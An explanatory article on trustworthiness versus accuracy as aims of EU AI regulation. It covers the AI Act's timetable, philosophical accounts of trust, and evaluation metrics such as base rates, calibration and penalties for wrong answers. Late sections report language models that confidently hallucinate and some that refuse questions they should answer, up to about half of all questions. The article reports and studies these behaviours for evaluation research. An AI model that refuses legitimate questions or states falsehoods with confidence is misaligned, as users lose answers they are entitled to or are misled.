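# Trustworthiness and accuracy as aims of AI regulation

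## What do accuracy and trustworthiness mean in AI policy?

Trustworthiness is a declared aim of much artificial intelligence (AI) regulation. The best-known example is the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose. Accuracy, meaning how often a system's outputs match the right answer, is a narrower idea and much easier to measure. Few people would call a system trustworthy if it were usually wrong, but how far accuracy can substitute for trustworthiness is disputed. The answer affects what developers must prove before they sell a system.

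Suppose a hospital buys a tool that reads chest scans and reports whether the patient has a certain disease. The developer tested it on 1,000 old scans, and its results matched specialists' diagnoses on 950 of them, an accuracy of 95%.

A doctor looking at one patient's scan still does not know whether it is among the 950 the tool reads correctly or the 50 it gets wrong. The doctor would want to know whether the tool more often misses the disease or raises false alarms, what in the image triggered this alert, and how certain this result is. The patient might ask whether the doctor examined the scan or just accepted the software's result, and who is responsible for a mistake. A regulator would ask who made the reference diagnoses, whether the accuracy figure will hold in a hospital with different scanners, what doctors do when the tool is wrong, and who decided that 50 errors in 1,000 are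 tolerable.

More detailed measurements of accuracy, such as error rates by type or by hospital, would settle some of these questions, but counting correct outputs can't show whether the doctor looked.

### The basic terms

Accuracy, in the narrow sense, is the share of a system's outputs that match a reference taken as correct. *Accuracy paradox* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2026), an article about false and misleading output from chatbots, describes that reference as a "ground truth" dataset fixed in advance. The score therefore depends on the quality of the dataset. If the specialists who labelled 1,000 scans shared a bad habit, a tool that copied the habit would score well. Lawyers also use the word more broadly. In EU data protection law, accuracy is a duty to keep personal data correct and up to date.

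Trust is an attitude, a person's willingness to depend on something despite risk and uncertainty. In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023) review research on trust in public-sector AI and give a similar definition. Theirs also includes uncertainty about the other party's intentions, which fits people better than machines. They warn that researchers define trust in so many ways that their findings are hard to compare.

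Trustworthiness consists of the qualities that make something deserve trust, whether or not anyone trusts it. People can therefore trust a system more or less than it deserves. A doctor who has watched an AI tool get forty easy scans right may trust it too much and stop looking at the images. A colleague who has had a bad experience with other hospital software may ignore a good tool. Laux and colleagues add that people from groups with a history of discrimination may reasonably distrust signals of trustworthiness that others accept. Given what they know, their distrust makes sense even if the particular system is sound. A survey of public trust in AI therefore measures people's attitudes and gives only indirect evidence of whether AI is trustworthy.

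Reliance means acting on a system's output, whatever one's attitude to the system. A nurse whose hospital requires staff to follow an AI tool's alerts relies on the tool without necessarily trusting it. Citizens often have no choice either when a public office adopts an algorithm. Reliance is appropriate when users accept correct outputs and reject wrong ones. Over-reliance means accepting wrong outputs that the user could have caught.

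Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a system reached an output. Many current systems are hard to interpret because they detect statistical patterns using more internal parameters than anyone can follow.

### Three parts of trustworthiness

Evaluators are drawn to accuracy because they can count it. Li and colleagues cite a review of studies that tested language models on legal work, in which 80.7% of the studies relied on quantitative metrics, most commonly measures of correct prediction. They argue that trustworthiness has three dimensions that such scores do not capture: epistemic validity, user perception, and interpretability. They made this distinction for large language models, the systems behind chatbots, but it also applies to the hospital tool.

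An output has epistemic validity when good reasons or evidence support it, not merely when it happens to be correct. Li and colleagues look for justified reasoning, verifiable knowledge, or at least a refutable argument. The scan-reading tool, for example, might respond to traces left by the hospital's portable scanner, which staff use for patients too ill to move. Those patients often have the disease, so the alerts are often right. But the alerts are not based on the patients' lungs, and they would go wrong once the hospital started using the portable scanner for everyone. Epistemic validity is a property of the output, or more exactly of the link between the output and what supports it.

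User perception and the reliance that follows from it are properties of the user. Fluent, confident output can lead people to stop checking, and two doctors may rely on the same tool in opposite ways. This part of the scheme strains the ordinary meaning of "trustworthiness", because a careless doctor does not make a tool less worthy of trust. It works better as a requirement that the product be designed to lead people, in real use, to accept its correct outputs and question its mistakes. Developers can influence this through wording, layout and warnings, and a regulator can test it.

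Interpretability is the user's access to the system's process. Li and colleagues count a system as interpretable if users can either trace its reasoning or see signals of uncertainty, though these are quite different. A tool that displays "60% sure" gives the doctor a reason to look again but doesn't show how it reached the result. Under the stricter definition above, only tracing the reasoning counts as interpretability. The percentage relates to calibration, which is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right.

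An answer can be well grounded even if nobody can follow the process that produced it, and a doctor with forty seconds per scan has no time to use even the clearest explanation. Still, the dimensions depend on one another. Access to the process matters mostly because it helps people judge how well grounded an answer is, and so how far to rely on it.

Li and colleagues also claim that the pursuit of accuracy can damage the other qualities. In what they call the accuracy paradox, users verify less as a system improves, so the errors that remain do more harm. They object to regulators treating accuracy as a proxy for everything else, not to better accuracy itself. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025), the preprint of the article, already separated the same three dimensions. The journal version adds an explicit warning that regulators may treat a system as compliant once it passes a benchmark,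 even if its answers lack grounding and its users cannot see why it gave them. The distinction between the dimensions does not depend on the paradox, which is a prediction about how people behave that only experiments can confirm.

### From the 2019 guidelines to the 2024 Act

European policy on trustworthy AI began with a much wider idea than accuracy. In 2019 the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, which the European Commission had appointed to advise it, published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The group defined trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and set out seven requirements:

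- human agency, with people overseeing the system
- a technically robust and safe design
- respect for privacy and sound handling of data
- transparency
- fairness, including diversity and the absence of discrimination
- the well-being of society and the environment
- accountability

Accuracy is not a separate requirement in this list, but the group's checklist for developers includes whether they can measure if a system makes an "unacceptable amount of inaccurate predictions". Several of the seven requirements, including human oversight and accountability, concern the people and institutions around a system at least as much as its outputs.

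In its 2020 White Paper, the Commission treated trust as a means to an economic end, the wider use of AI. It described lack of trust as a main factor holding back that use, and proposed a regulatory framework that would create an "ecosystem of trust" and so give citizens the confidence to take up AI. It also thought it essential that public services, especially in healthcare and transport, start deploying AI rapidly.

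In 2021 the Commission proposed the AI Act to promote the uptake of AI and deal with its risks. The central mechanism was the conformity assessment, a check of a high-risk system against the legal requirements before it goes on sale. Laux and colleagues charge that, by the time of this proposal, the Commission had come to equate trustworthiness with acceptable risk. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then amended the text. According to *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline from the European Parliament's research service, their changes included a chapter on general-purpose AI models, which include large language models. The Act appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July 2024 and entered into force on 1 August.

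### The premise that trustworthy AI will be used

The reasoning behind this history is that rules make AI systems trustworthy, people notice that the systems are trustworthy and therefore trust them, and this trust leads people to use them. The European Commission still reasons this way. In its *Frequently Asked Questions* on the Act, it lists lack of trust as a cause of slower uptake by public authorities, businesses and citizens, and on its *AI Act* page it promises that the law "ensures that Europeans can trust what AI has to offer".

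As Laux and colleagues concede, nobody can create trust on command, so showing people that a system deserves it is probably the best a regulator can do. But each step in this reasoning can fail. People may never notice the safeguards, or may not believe in them. People can also use a system without trusting it, as the example of the nurse with the compulsory alerts shows.

Laux and colleagues point to studies in which trust in institutions is correlated with acceptance of technological risks, but it is not settled which causes the other. If people accept a risk because they trust the regulator, the AI Act will work only if they trust the Act and the bodies that enforce it. If instead they trust the regulator because they are already comfortable with the technology, more will depend on how AI turns out in practice and on the public's general attitude to it.

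Uptake is also weak evidence of whether a tool deserves trust. If doctors used the scan-reading tool more every year because they had stopped checking it, the policy would look successful by that measure.

### Risk tiers and the current timetable

The Act sorts AI systems into four tiers. The top tier consists of practices that lawmakers banned because they considered the risk unacceptable. There are now nine, including certain kinds of social scoring and emotion recognition at work. The second tier, high-risk systems, carries the main product requirements. Providers (the parties that develop a system or place it on the market) must, among other things, manage risks, control data quality, keep logs, allow for human oversight and give instructions to deployers (the parties that use the system professionally). A system can be high-risk either under Annex III, which lists sensitive uses in eight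 areas such as recruitment, exam scoring and credit scoring, or under Annex I, as part of a product that EU safety law already regulates. For the third tier, which includes chatbots and deepfake generators, the main duty is to tell people that they are dealing with a machine or looking at synthetic content. All other systems are minimal risk and carry no obligations. An estimate from when the Commission was preparing the proposal put 85% of systems in this last tier.

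Most of the high-risk rules do not yet apply. Lawmakers postponed them through the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. Accounts differ on when they adopted it: the European Parliament's research service gives 29 May 2026, but the official text records Parliament's position on 16 June, the Council's decision on 29 June and signature on 8 July. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect on 27 July, a date that FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, also shows. The main dates are now these:

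| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions and the first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; start of enforcement |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for Annex III high-risk systems (previously 2 August 2026) |
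| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products (previously 2 August 2027) |

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has asked for comments on a draft template for the fundamental rights assessments that some deployers of Annex III systems must carry out starting in 2027.

Lawmakers said the delay was mainly because national authorities and the harmonised standards were not ready. A provider who follows these European technical standards is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements. In May 2023, the Commission asked the European standards bodies to deliver them by April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline and a later one, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management.

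The hospital tool would normally count as a medical device, so the 2028 date would apply. But if the provider has lawfully sold one unit of the same type and model before that date, it may keep selling others without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

The tool may also be exempted from the high-risk requirements before they apply to it. The law firm Hogan Lovells describes a Commission proposal of 16 December 2025 that would move medical devices to a different section of Annex I, as the 2026 amendment has already done for machinery. The Petrie-Flom Center at Harvard Law School explains that, under this proposal, the high-risk requirements would no longer apply to medical AI unless the Commission reinstated some of them. In early December 2026, after Parliament's health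 committee had dealt with the medical device reform, the TÜV-Verband warned that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. The TÜV-Verband is a German association whose members carry out product inspections, so it has an interest in the outcome.

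## Can an AI system be trustworthy, or only reliable?

Some philosophers think the phrase "trustworthy AI" makes no sense, because a machine can be reliable but never trustworthy. The dispute depends on what trust adds to reliance. People rely on their cars and are disappointed when one won't start. But when a friend gives away a secret, the person who confided in them feels betrayed and can fairly demand an apology. Many philosophers think this possibility of betrayal is what distinguishes trust from mere reliance.

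Kelp and Simion's *Trustworthy AI* (2024) borrows an example from the philosopher Katherine Hawley. A man brings extra sandwiches to work every day. His colleagues can reasonably rely on him to bring them tomorrow, but he never promised to, so they have no right to feel betrayed if he doesn't. The question for AI is whether anyone can say that a machine ought to do something, rather than only predict that it will.

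### The dilemma

Epistemic accounts, which are based on knowledge and belief, treat trust as a rational calculation. Someone who trusts a doctor's diagnosis has estimated how likely the doctor is to be right and weighed the gains and losses of depending on the diagnosis. The calculation doesn't require the doctor to have a mind, so it applies equally well to the scan-reading tool. It also applies to a laptop battery, so it doesn't distinguish trust from reliance.

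Andrea Ferrario and colleagues argue that a doctor at first relies on a medical AI tool while checking its performance, and begins to trust it once the checking stops. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, reply that people rely on many things without monitoring them, so not checking can't be what turns reliance into trust.

On motivational accounts, trust also depends on the trusted person's motives. Annette Baier, whose 1986 article shaped the debate, holds that to trust people is to rely on their goodwill. Other philosophers replace goodwill with the trusted person's interests or moral obligations. Hawley's own account does not fit neatly in this group, because she holds that trustworthy people avoid leaving commitments unfulfilled, whatever their motives. Her account is still hard to apply to machines, since they do not literally make commitments.

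Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, set out the argument that critics build on motivational accounts:

1. Something is trustworthy only if it has the right motives or goodwill, or adheres to moral obligations towards the person trusting it.
2. AI systems have no motives, goodwill or moral obligations.
3. Therefore AI systems cannot be trustworthy.

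Some critics argue that calling an AI system either trustworthy or untrustworthy is a category mistake, like asking what colour a number is. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who sat on the expert group behind the EU's 2019 guidelines, called trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense". Another critic, Mark Ryan, proposes replacing the phrase with "reliable AI".

So the phrase "trustworthy AI" seems either redundant or confused. It means "reliable AI" if trust is an expectation of good performance, and it means nothing if trust needs goodwill or commitment. Zanotti and colleagues point out that the practical result is the same, because either way reliability is all anyone can ask of a machine.

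### Ways to keep the phrase

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. A few philosophers reject the second. Georg Starke and colleagues claim that AI systems have a minimal kind of agency, and compare them to the Berlin key, which its owner can't remove from the lock without locking the door. The key helps get people to lock the door, so in a weak sense it acts. Durán and Pozzi doubt that such weak agency can support responsibility. Their doubt seems justified, since nobody would hold the key responsible for a burglary.

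Most defenders reject the first premise instead. Zanotti and colleagues argue that the phrase "trustworthy AI" is meant to cover what performance leaves out, since accuracy is only part of one of the seven requirements in the 2019 guidelines. Their example is software that detects skin cancer, which can match dermatologists in tests and still do much worse on dark skin. Nobody can reconstruct how it reached a given diagnosis, and it may be unclear who is responsible for a wrong one.

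They therefore propose separate concepts of trust for people and for AI, which share the idea that reliability is necessary but not enough. A person who is vulnerable and can't be sure of the outcome also needs a further guarantee. When a colleague holds a ladder, that guarantee is the colleague's moral obligation not to let go. For an AI system, it comes from fairness, transparency, respect for users' autonomy and human oversight.

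A critic can object that this only stretches the word "trustworthy", since a law could require fairness and oversight without mentioning trust. Zanotti and colleagues answer that "reliance" hardly captures the user's vulnerability, and that building ethics into the concept of reliability would tempt people to treat responsibility as a design problem. Both answers are weak, because people who rely on a parachute are vulnerable too, and a developer can treat "trustworthiness" as a design problem just as easily. The remaining argument is the practical one that a single word can remind policymakers to look beyond performance.

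Durán and Pozzi divide trust into reliance and an "extra factor", a term they take from Hawley. This separates the question of whether a system's outputs are good enough to depend on from the question of whether the system has anything like a doctor's commitment to a patient's well-being. They illustrate the difference with a neural network that its developers said could identify criminals from photographs of faces with about 95% accuracy. Even if that figure were right, a judge who jailed people for the shape of their noses would violate their right to due process. The division lets researchers study reliability without first settling what trust is. But it does not resolve the dilemma, because people can still dispute whether machines can have the extra factor, and Durán and Pozzi find problems with every proposal for what that factor is.

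Margit Sutrop argues that when people speak of trusting AI, they really mean trusting those who develop, deploy and use it. Philip Nickel holds that a doctor who lets a tool decide something gives it a limited authority and can expect it to work as it ought to, but its makers have the moral obligation to ensure that it does. Joanna Bryson warns that companies could use talk of trustworthy machines to shift blame onto their software.

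These accounts offer an answer to the patient who asked who is responsible for a mistake, and they focus on parties that a court can hold liable. Their main difficulty is that good people can still release a bad tool, because developers can't always foresee what a system that learns from data will do. It is also not always clear who "the people behind the system" are. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, describe a rescue robot whose AI components could easily involve hundreds of developers, with little information about the quality of their work.

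In *Network of AI and trustworthy* (2023), Fei Song argues that trustworthy AI needs both reliable technology and trustworthy people around it. Kelp and Simion object that a network of people and technology can treat some groups unjustly even if everyone in it means well and every component works. To find the injustice, someone would have to look at how the whole network treats people, since inspecting each part would not reveal it.

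### Obligations without a mind

Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, offer the most developed alternative to accounts that base trustworthiness on goodwill. They define trustworthiness as a disposition to meet one's obligations, and argue that a thing can have obligations because it has a function. A heart ought to pump blood, although it has no motives. In the same sense, an AI system ought to do what it is for, and it is more trustworthy the more strongly it is disposed to do so.

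A design function depends on what the designers intended. An etiological function depends on history, so knives have the function of cutting because earlier knives cut well and people therefore kept making them. The two can conflict when the design is bad. Suppose the plan for a cancer-detection tool leaves out the simplest tumours. The tool works as designed, but it fails its etiological obligation, because tools of that kind exist because they find tumours. Simion and Kelp say the etiological obligation takes priority.

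This is also a reason requirements might differ between systems. A credit-scoring system plausibly owes applicants an explanation, because they need to know how to improve their scores. Simion and Kelp think a diagnostic tool owes patients much less, since a lay person would understand little of the explanation. Whether they are right depends on what explanations achieve in practice.

Carter (2023), in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, raises an objection using YouTube's recommender system, whose function is to keep people watching and which researchers have linked to the spread of conspiracy videos. If any function can create the relevant obligations, the recommender is perfectly trustworthy as long as people keep watching. If only functions of representing the world accurately can create them, as in diagnosis, the recommender does not qualify as trustworthy, but neither do most other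 AI systems, including AlphaCode, which writes computer programs.

Kelp and Simion accept that any function counts. They say the recommender can be trustworthy at keeping people watching, just as someone can be a trustworthy gang member. On their view, moral norms determine whether and how people should use it, but not how trustworthy it is. The reply is consistent, but it makes the concept much less useful for policy. A lawmaker who wants to protect viewers would learn little from hearing that the system was trustworthy, and would have to decide separately which functions are acceptable.

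### How computational reliabilism works

All these accounts require reliability, at least in the sense of doing the job dependably. Computational reliabilism is a theory of when someone, such as a doctor, is justified in believing a system's output even though nobody can follow how the system reached it. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, developed it for computer simulations, and Durán later extended it to AI.

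The philosopher Paul Humphreys called a process epistemically opaque to people who do not know all the steps that matter to its result. Large computations are permanently opaque to humans, because no one has the time or memory to check every step. If checking every step were the only way to justify a belief, nobody could justify believing their output.

The solution draws on Alvin Goldman's process reliabilism, which holds that a belief is justified if it results from a process that tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. Goldman compares such a process to a reliable espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine makes it likely that the next will be good too, whereas a good cup from an unreliable machine is luck. Durán and Formanek apply the principle to computation, arguing that a person's belief in a proposition *p* is justified if it results from a reliable computational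 process *m*.

Goldman does not require people to show that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek do, and since nobody can inspect every step, the evidence has to come largely from outside the computation. They list four sources:

- verification and validation, which check that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match observations
- robustness analysis, which checks whether different models give the same result
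- a history of successes and failures with similar methods
- expert knowledge, which is weak evidence by itself

Each source needs its own justification. A validation test, for instance, is only as reliable as its measurements. Durán and Formanek admit they cannot say where this chain of justification ends.

*In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) sorts the evidence that an AI system is reliable into three types of "reliability indicator". The first is technical performance, including accuracy. The second is scientific practice, such as whether the system makes proper use of established concepts and theories. The third is scrutiny by other people, through debate, replication or clinical trials. For the scan-reading tool, the developer would report error rates, specialists would check that the tool responds to signs of disease in the lungs, and other hospitals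 would try to reproduce the results. A doctor could then be justified in believing an alert without knowing how the tool produced it.

The indicators need to be independent because any one of them can mislead. The tool that responded to the portable scanner would have had a good record in its own hospital, and only a check on what it was responding to would have exposed the problem. Durán makes the same point about the network that supposedly recognised criminals. Its accuracy came almost entirely from matching facial traits between the training and test photographs, with no theory of what leads to crime, so he denies that its 95% score showed it to be reliable. Yet in their joint paper, Durán and Pozzi were willing to call the same network reliable because of that score. Even for supporters of the theory, what counts as reliable depends on which indicators they require.

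### Does an average justify a single answer?

Durán and Pozzi imagine a diagnostic system that usually agrees with cancer specialists but classifies one patient with cancer as healthy. The system is still reliable by the theory's definition, but that does not help the patient. A reliabilist can answer that a justified belief may be false. The doctor had good grounds and was unlucky, as can happen with any medical test.

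That answer works for ordinary errors, but Humphreys argued that a single serious failure can destroy the case for relying on a system even if it hardly changes the error rate. Durán gives the example of the first Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch. Its guidance software, reused from Ariane 4, had worked on every earlier flight, but the new rocket's speed produced a number too large for the program to store.

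Durán replies that such a failure reveals a fault in the indicators. They may be inadequate for new conditions, as when people began wearing masks in front of face-recognition software designed for bare faces. They may be the wrong ones, as with the criminal faces. An indicator may also be missing. NarxCare, American software that scores patients' risk of misusing drugs, wrongly flagged one woman because her pets' prescriptions were listed under her name, and nobody had checked for that. If the failure was instead a random glitch, Durán thinks people can remain confident in the system. He suggests running it again under similar conditions, since the same grave error is very unlikely to occur twice by chance.

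This advice is useful to an investigator, but only after the harm has happened. The rerun is also weaker evidence than it seems, because many programs always give the same output for the same input. A repeated error shows that the system has a fault, but not how many other patients the fault affects.

The objection about the single patient is stronger when it concerns which cases the average covers. A skin-cancer detector may be reliable on average but unreliable for patients with dark skin. A doctor treating one of these patients needs the detector's record for similar patients, because the overall figure may be misleading. Records for narrower groups are more relevant but include fewer cases, and none is specific to one person. A human specialist's record has the same limits. So the objection doesn't refute computational reliabilism, but it shows that a single accuracy figure is often too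 coarse to justify belief in a particular answer.

Schmidt and Blatt identify two further gaps in the theory. First, the process that produces a belief includes the user as well as the machine. When the rescue robot's screen shows "door, 100%", a novice may take this as certain, while someone who knows the system's limits stays cautious. The same output can lead to a justified belief in one person and an unjustified one in another. Second, the theory sets no threshold for how often a process must be right, which they argue should depend on the moral stakes. Since most users can't examine the indicators themselves, they have to depend on institutions that certify systems.

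### What a regulator would certify

Under an epistemic account, a regulator should certify performance. Under computational reliabilism, the certifier must check not only the system's score but also how the developer ran the tests, on which patients, and whether anyone independent has repeated them. If Schmidt and Blatt are right, the certificate should also specify who will use the tool and for what, since a tool that is reliable when used by a specialist may not be reliable when used by a novice. A function-based account also supports certifying performance, but someone must first decide what the system is for and whether that purpose is acceptable.

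If trust applies only to people and institutions, the regulator should certify the organisation by checking who answers for failures, how it handles complaints and whether it withdraws faulty products. The regulator would still need to test the products, because a conscientious company can sell a tool that misses tumours. Zanotti and colleagues would have the regulator check both performance and the ethical requirements, and would still call a system that meets both "trustworthy".

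Ryan would stop calling AI systems "trustworthy", and Pepijn Al agrees in *(E)-Trust and Its Function*. Al concedes, though, that the usual case against trust in AI has counterarguments, such as that people trust animals and institutions. Bareis, in *The trustification of AI* (2024), gives regulators a more practical reason for caution. Bareis argues that the EU's framework never defines trust and presents its own conformity system as the sign of trustworthiness, which makes the claim slightly circular.

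Dropping the word "trustworthy" would do less harm than its defenders fear, provided the duties stayed. A law can require human oversight, fair treatment and a liable party without calling the result trustworthy. But "reliable AI" could come to mean only "accurate AI", and the other duties would then look like extras. Keeping the word carries the opposite risk, because a hospital that sees "trustworthy" on a certificate may assume that someone has checked how its own doctors will use the tool, when the certifier tested only the software.

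## What does an accuracy score leave out?

An accuracy score gives every case the same weight. When a disease is rare, nearly everyone tested is healthy, so the score mostly shows how well a tool handles healthy people.

Suppose 10,000 people have a routine chest scan and 200 of them have the disease. A tool that never flags anyone is right about the 9,800 healthy people and wrong about the 200 ill ones, so its accuracy is 98%. A second tool flags 90% of the ill (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of the healthy (its specificity).

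| | Tool that never raises an alarm | Tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people found | 0 of 200 | 180 of 200 |
| Healthy people cleared | 9,800 | 8,820 |
| False alarms | 0 | 980 |
| Accuracy | 98% | 90% |

The useless tool has the better score. Only 180 of the useful tool's 1,160 alarms are right, about 16%. A doctor who knows that the tool is "90% accurate" could easily think that an alarm means a 90% chance of disease. That would be true in a specialist clinic where half the patients are ill, because the tool would then raise nine true alarms for every false one. The chance that an alarm is right depends on the base rate, the share of the people tested who have the disease.

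*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an app that claims to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, with "99.8% accuracy". Melanoma is so rare in the general population that an app could come close to that figure by always answering "no melanoma". Developers can also use recall, which is another name for sensitivity, or precision, which is the share of alarms that are right (16% in the example above). Balanced accuracy averages the success rates for ill and healthy people, which gives the tool that never raises an alarm 50% and the other tool 90%.

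Choosing among these measures means deciding how bad each kind of error is. Suppose a missed case is *U* times as bad as a false alarm. The silent tool does 200*U* units of harm and the other does 20*U* + 980, so the second is better if *U* is more than about 5.4. Anyone who ranks the tools by plain accuracy has set *U* at 1, perhaps without noticing. But Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that using any such number assumes that a patient's death can be weighed against the efficiency of a health system, which is controversial.

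An accuracy score also doesn't show which patients the errors affect. If two tools each misread the scans of 50 patients out of 1,000, and no patient is misread by both, they disagree about 100 patients although both are 95% accurate. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) argue that such disagreement is normal. Developers make many choices about data, model type and settings, and different choices can produce equally accurate models that decide the same person's case differently. The researchers suggest training several versions and reporting how much they disagree about each person.

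Comparing the answers of several versions of a model would give a doctor some evidence about the patient in the room, which an overall accuracy score can't. Agreement is less informative than disagreement, though, because ten versions trained on one hospital's scans might all respond to the use of a portable scanner and agree for the same bad reason.

### Guessing and declining to answer

Language models can also answer "I don't know." Suppose we give two models the same 100 questions. Model A answers all of them and gets 60 right. Model B answers 60, gets 54 right and declines the other 40. A has the higher accuracy, 60% to 54%, although 40 of its answers are wrong and only 6 of B's are.

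Testers can change this result by deducting points for errors. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *L* points. If a model has probability *p* of being right, answering earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* points on average. This is better than the 0 points for "I don't know" only when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). So a tester who wants models to answer only when their confidence exceeds *t* should set *L* = *t*/(1 − *t*).

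| Threshold *t* | Penalty *L* | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 54 |
| 50% | 1 | 20 | 48 |
| 75% | 3 | −60 | 36 |
| 90% | 9 | −300 | 0 |

B overtakes A at a threshold of only 15%. If the models gave the same answers to the 60 questions that both attempted, A's higher accuracy came entirely from its 40 extra answers, of which just 6 (15%) were right.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) defines a hallucination as a plausible falsehood that a model states with confidence. It argues that hallucinations persist partly because developers tune and select models using tests that give no credit for admitting ignorance. On such a test, as in a school exam without negative marking, a guess can raise the score but never lower it. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine scored answers simply as right or wrong.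 The tenth gave partial credit for expressing uncertainty, but may have given less than for a fair answer containing a hallucination. They proposed that test instructions state how confident a model should be before answering and the penalty for a wrong answer. (Their preprint mistakenly gives the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2 instead of 3.)

Two of OpenAI's own models illustrate the effect. The company's accompanying post, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), compares them on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

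| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Declined | 52% | 1% |

The older model, o4-mini, is slightly more accurate than the newer one but makes almost three times as many errors. If each correct answer earned 1 point and each error lost 1 point, o4-mini would score −51 per 100 questions and the newer model would score −4. A model that declined every question would score 0, which is better than either.

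The journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), adds an experiment with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered 4,326 SimpleQA questions, with and without a safeguard that had it answer twice, compare the two answers and decline if they were inconsistent. The safeguard reduced errors in all four models, but it reduced accuracy too, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 49% to 36% for Grok 4. A developer aiming for the highest accuracy score would therefore have left it out.

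When the instructions stated a penalty of 1 point, the safeguard raised every model's score, with Gemini's rising from 0.46 to 0.55 per question. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they were still answering too often even after being told the penalty.

The experiment supports the claim about incentives by showing that accuracy scores make a useful safeguard look bad. It is less direct evidence for the claim about causes, because it doesn't show how much of the hallucination in today's models comes from developers trying to raise those scores. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, concede that real users rarely state how confident they want a model to be.

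### Tests that score abstention in 2026

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, now uses such scoring on a prominent leaderboard. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the test, which has 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. Its index is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the number of questions and multiplied by 100. Each wrong answer therefore carries a penalty of 1, so a model should answer only if it is more than 50% confident. Only three of the first 36 models scored above zero. Grok 4 and GPT-5 were the most accurate at 39%, but Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest index, 4.8, with 36% accuracy and fewer wrong answers.

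The test also reports a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, including those it declined. Model B above would have a rate of 6 in 46, or 13%, although it got only 6% of all the questions wrong, and 10% of those it answered. Model A's rate would be 100%, because it never declined.

*Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, a DeepLearning.AI news item, reports that the company then added the test to its main index and removed three benchmarks, including one of general knowledge. *Bigger models are not the way* (2026), a personal blog post on arrowtsx.dev, quotes the company's figures, in which hallucination rates by June 2026 ranged from 28% for the open model GLM-5.2 to 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, with GPT-5.5 at 86%.

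In October 2026 the company removed questions that had become too easy, which by itself lowered most models' scores, according to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* page. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that a then-unreleased Google model had a rate of 4.2% on this harder set, the lowest among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. If the rate is still defined the same way, the model gave at most about 2 wrong answers per 100 questions. Frequent guessing is therefore not inevitable in language models.

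Tests that reward caution can rank a model highly even if it declines too often. A model that declined every question would have ranked fourth in the first round of the AA-Omniscience test. Some newer tests therefore count needless refusals too. *Know2Guess* (2026) separates questions that models should answer from questions that they should decline. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, declined every question it should have, but also 36% of those it should have answered. Llama-3-8B declined only 11% of the questions it should have. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), GPT-5-Mini declined about half of all questions.

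The wording of a question also matters. *PhantomBench* (2026) asked six models about concepts that do not exist. The models made something up 33% of the time when asked what a concept meant, but 16% of the time when asked whether it existed. So they sometimes had the relevant knowledge but did not apply it. These three results come mostly from small or older models, so they are better evidence about what tests should measure than about the best current systems.

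### Calibration

The penalty rule works only if a model's confidence means something. A model is calibrated if, among the answers to which it gives confidence *c*, the share that are right is *c*:

P(right | stated confidence = *c*) = *c*, for every *c*

The statistician Philip Dawid's standard for weather forecasters was the same. On the days when a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it should rain about 70% of the time. Here is how 100 answers from an imaginary model might look:

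| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 50% | 0 points |
| 70% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 10 points |
| 90% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 10 points |

This model's accuracy is 68%, and it is overconfident when it states 70% or 90%. A common summary, the expected calibration error, weights each row's gap by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (nₖ/N) × |aₖ − cₖ|

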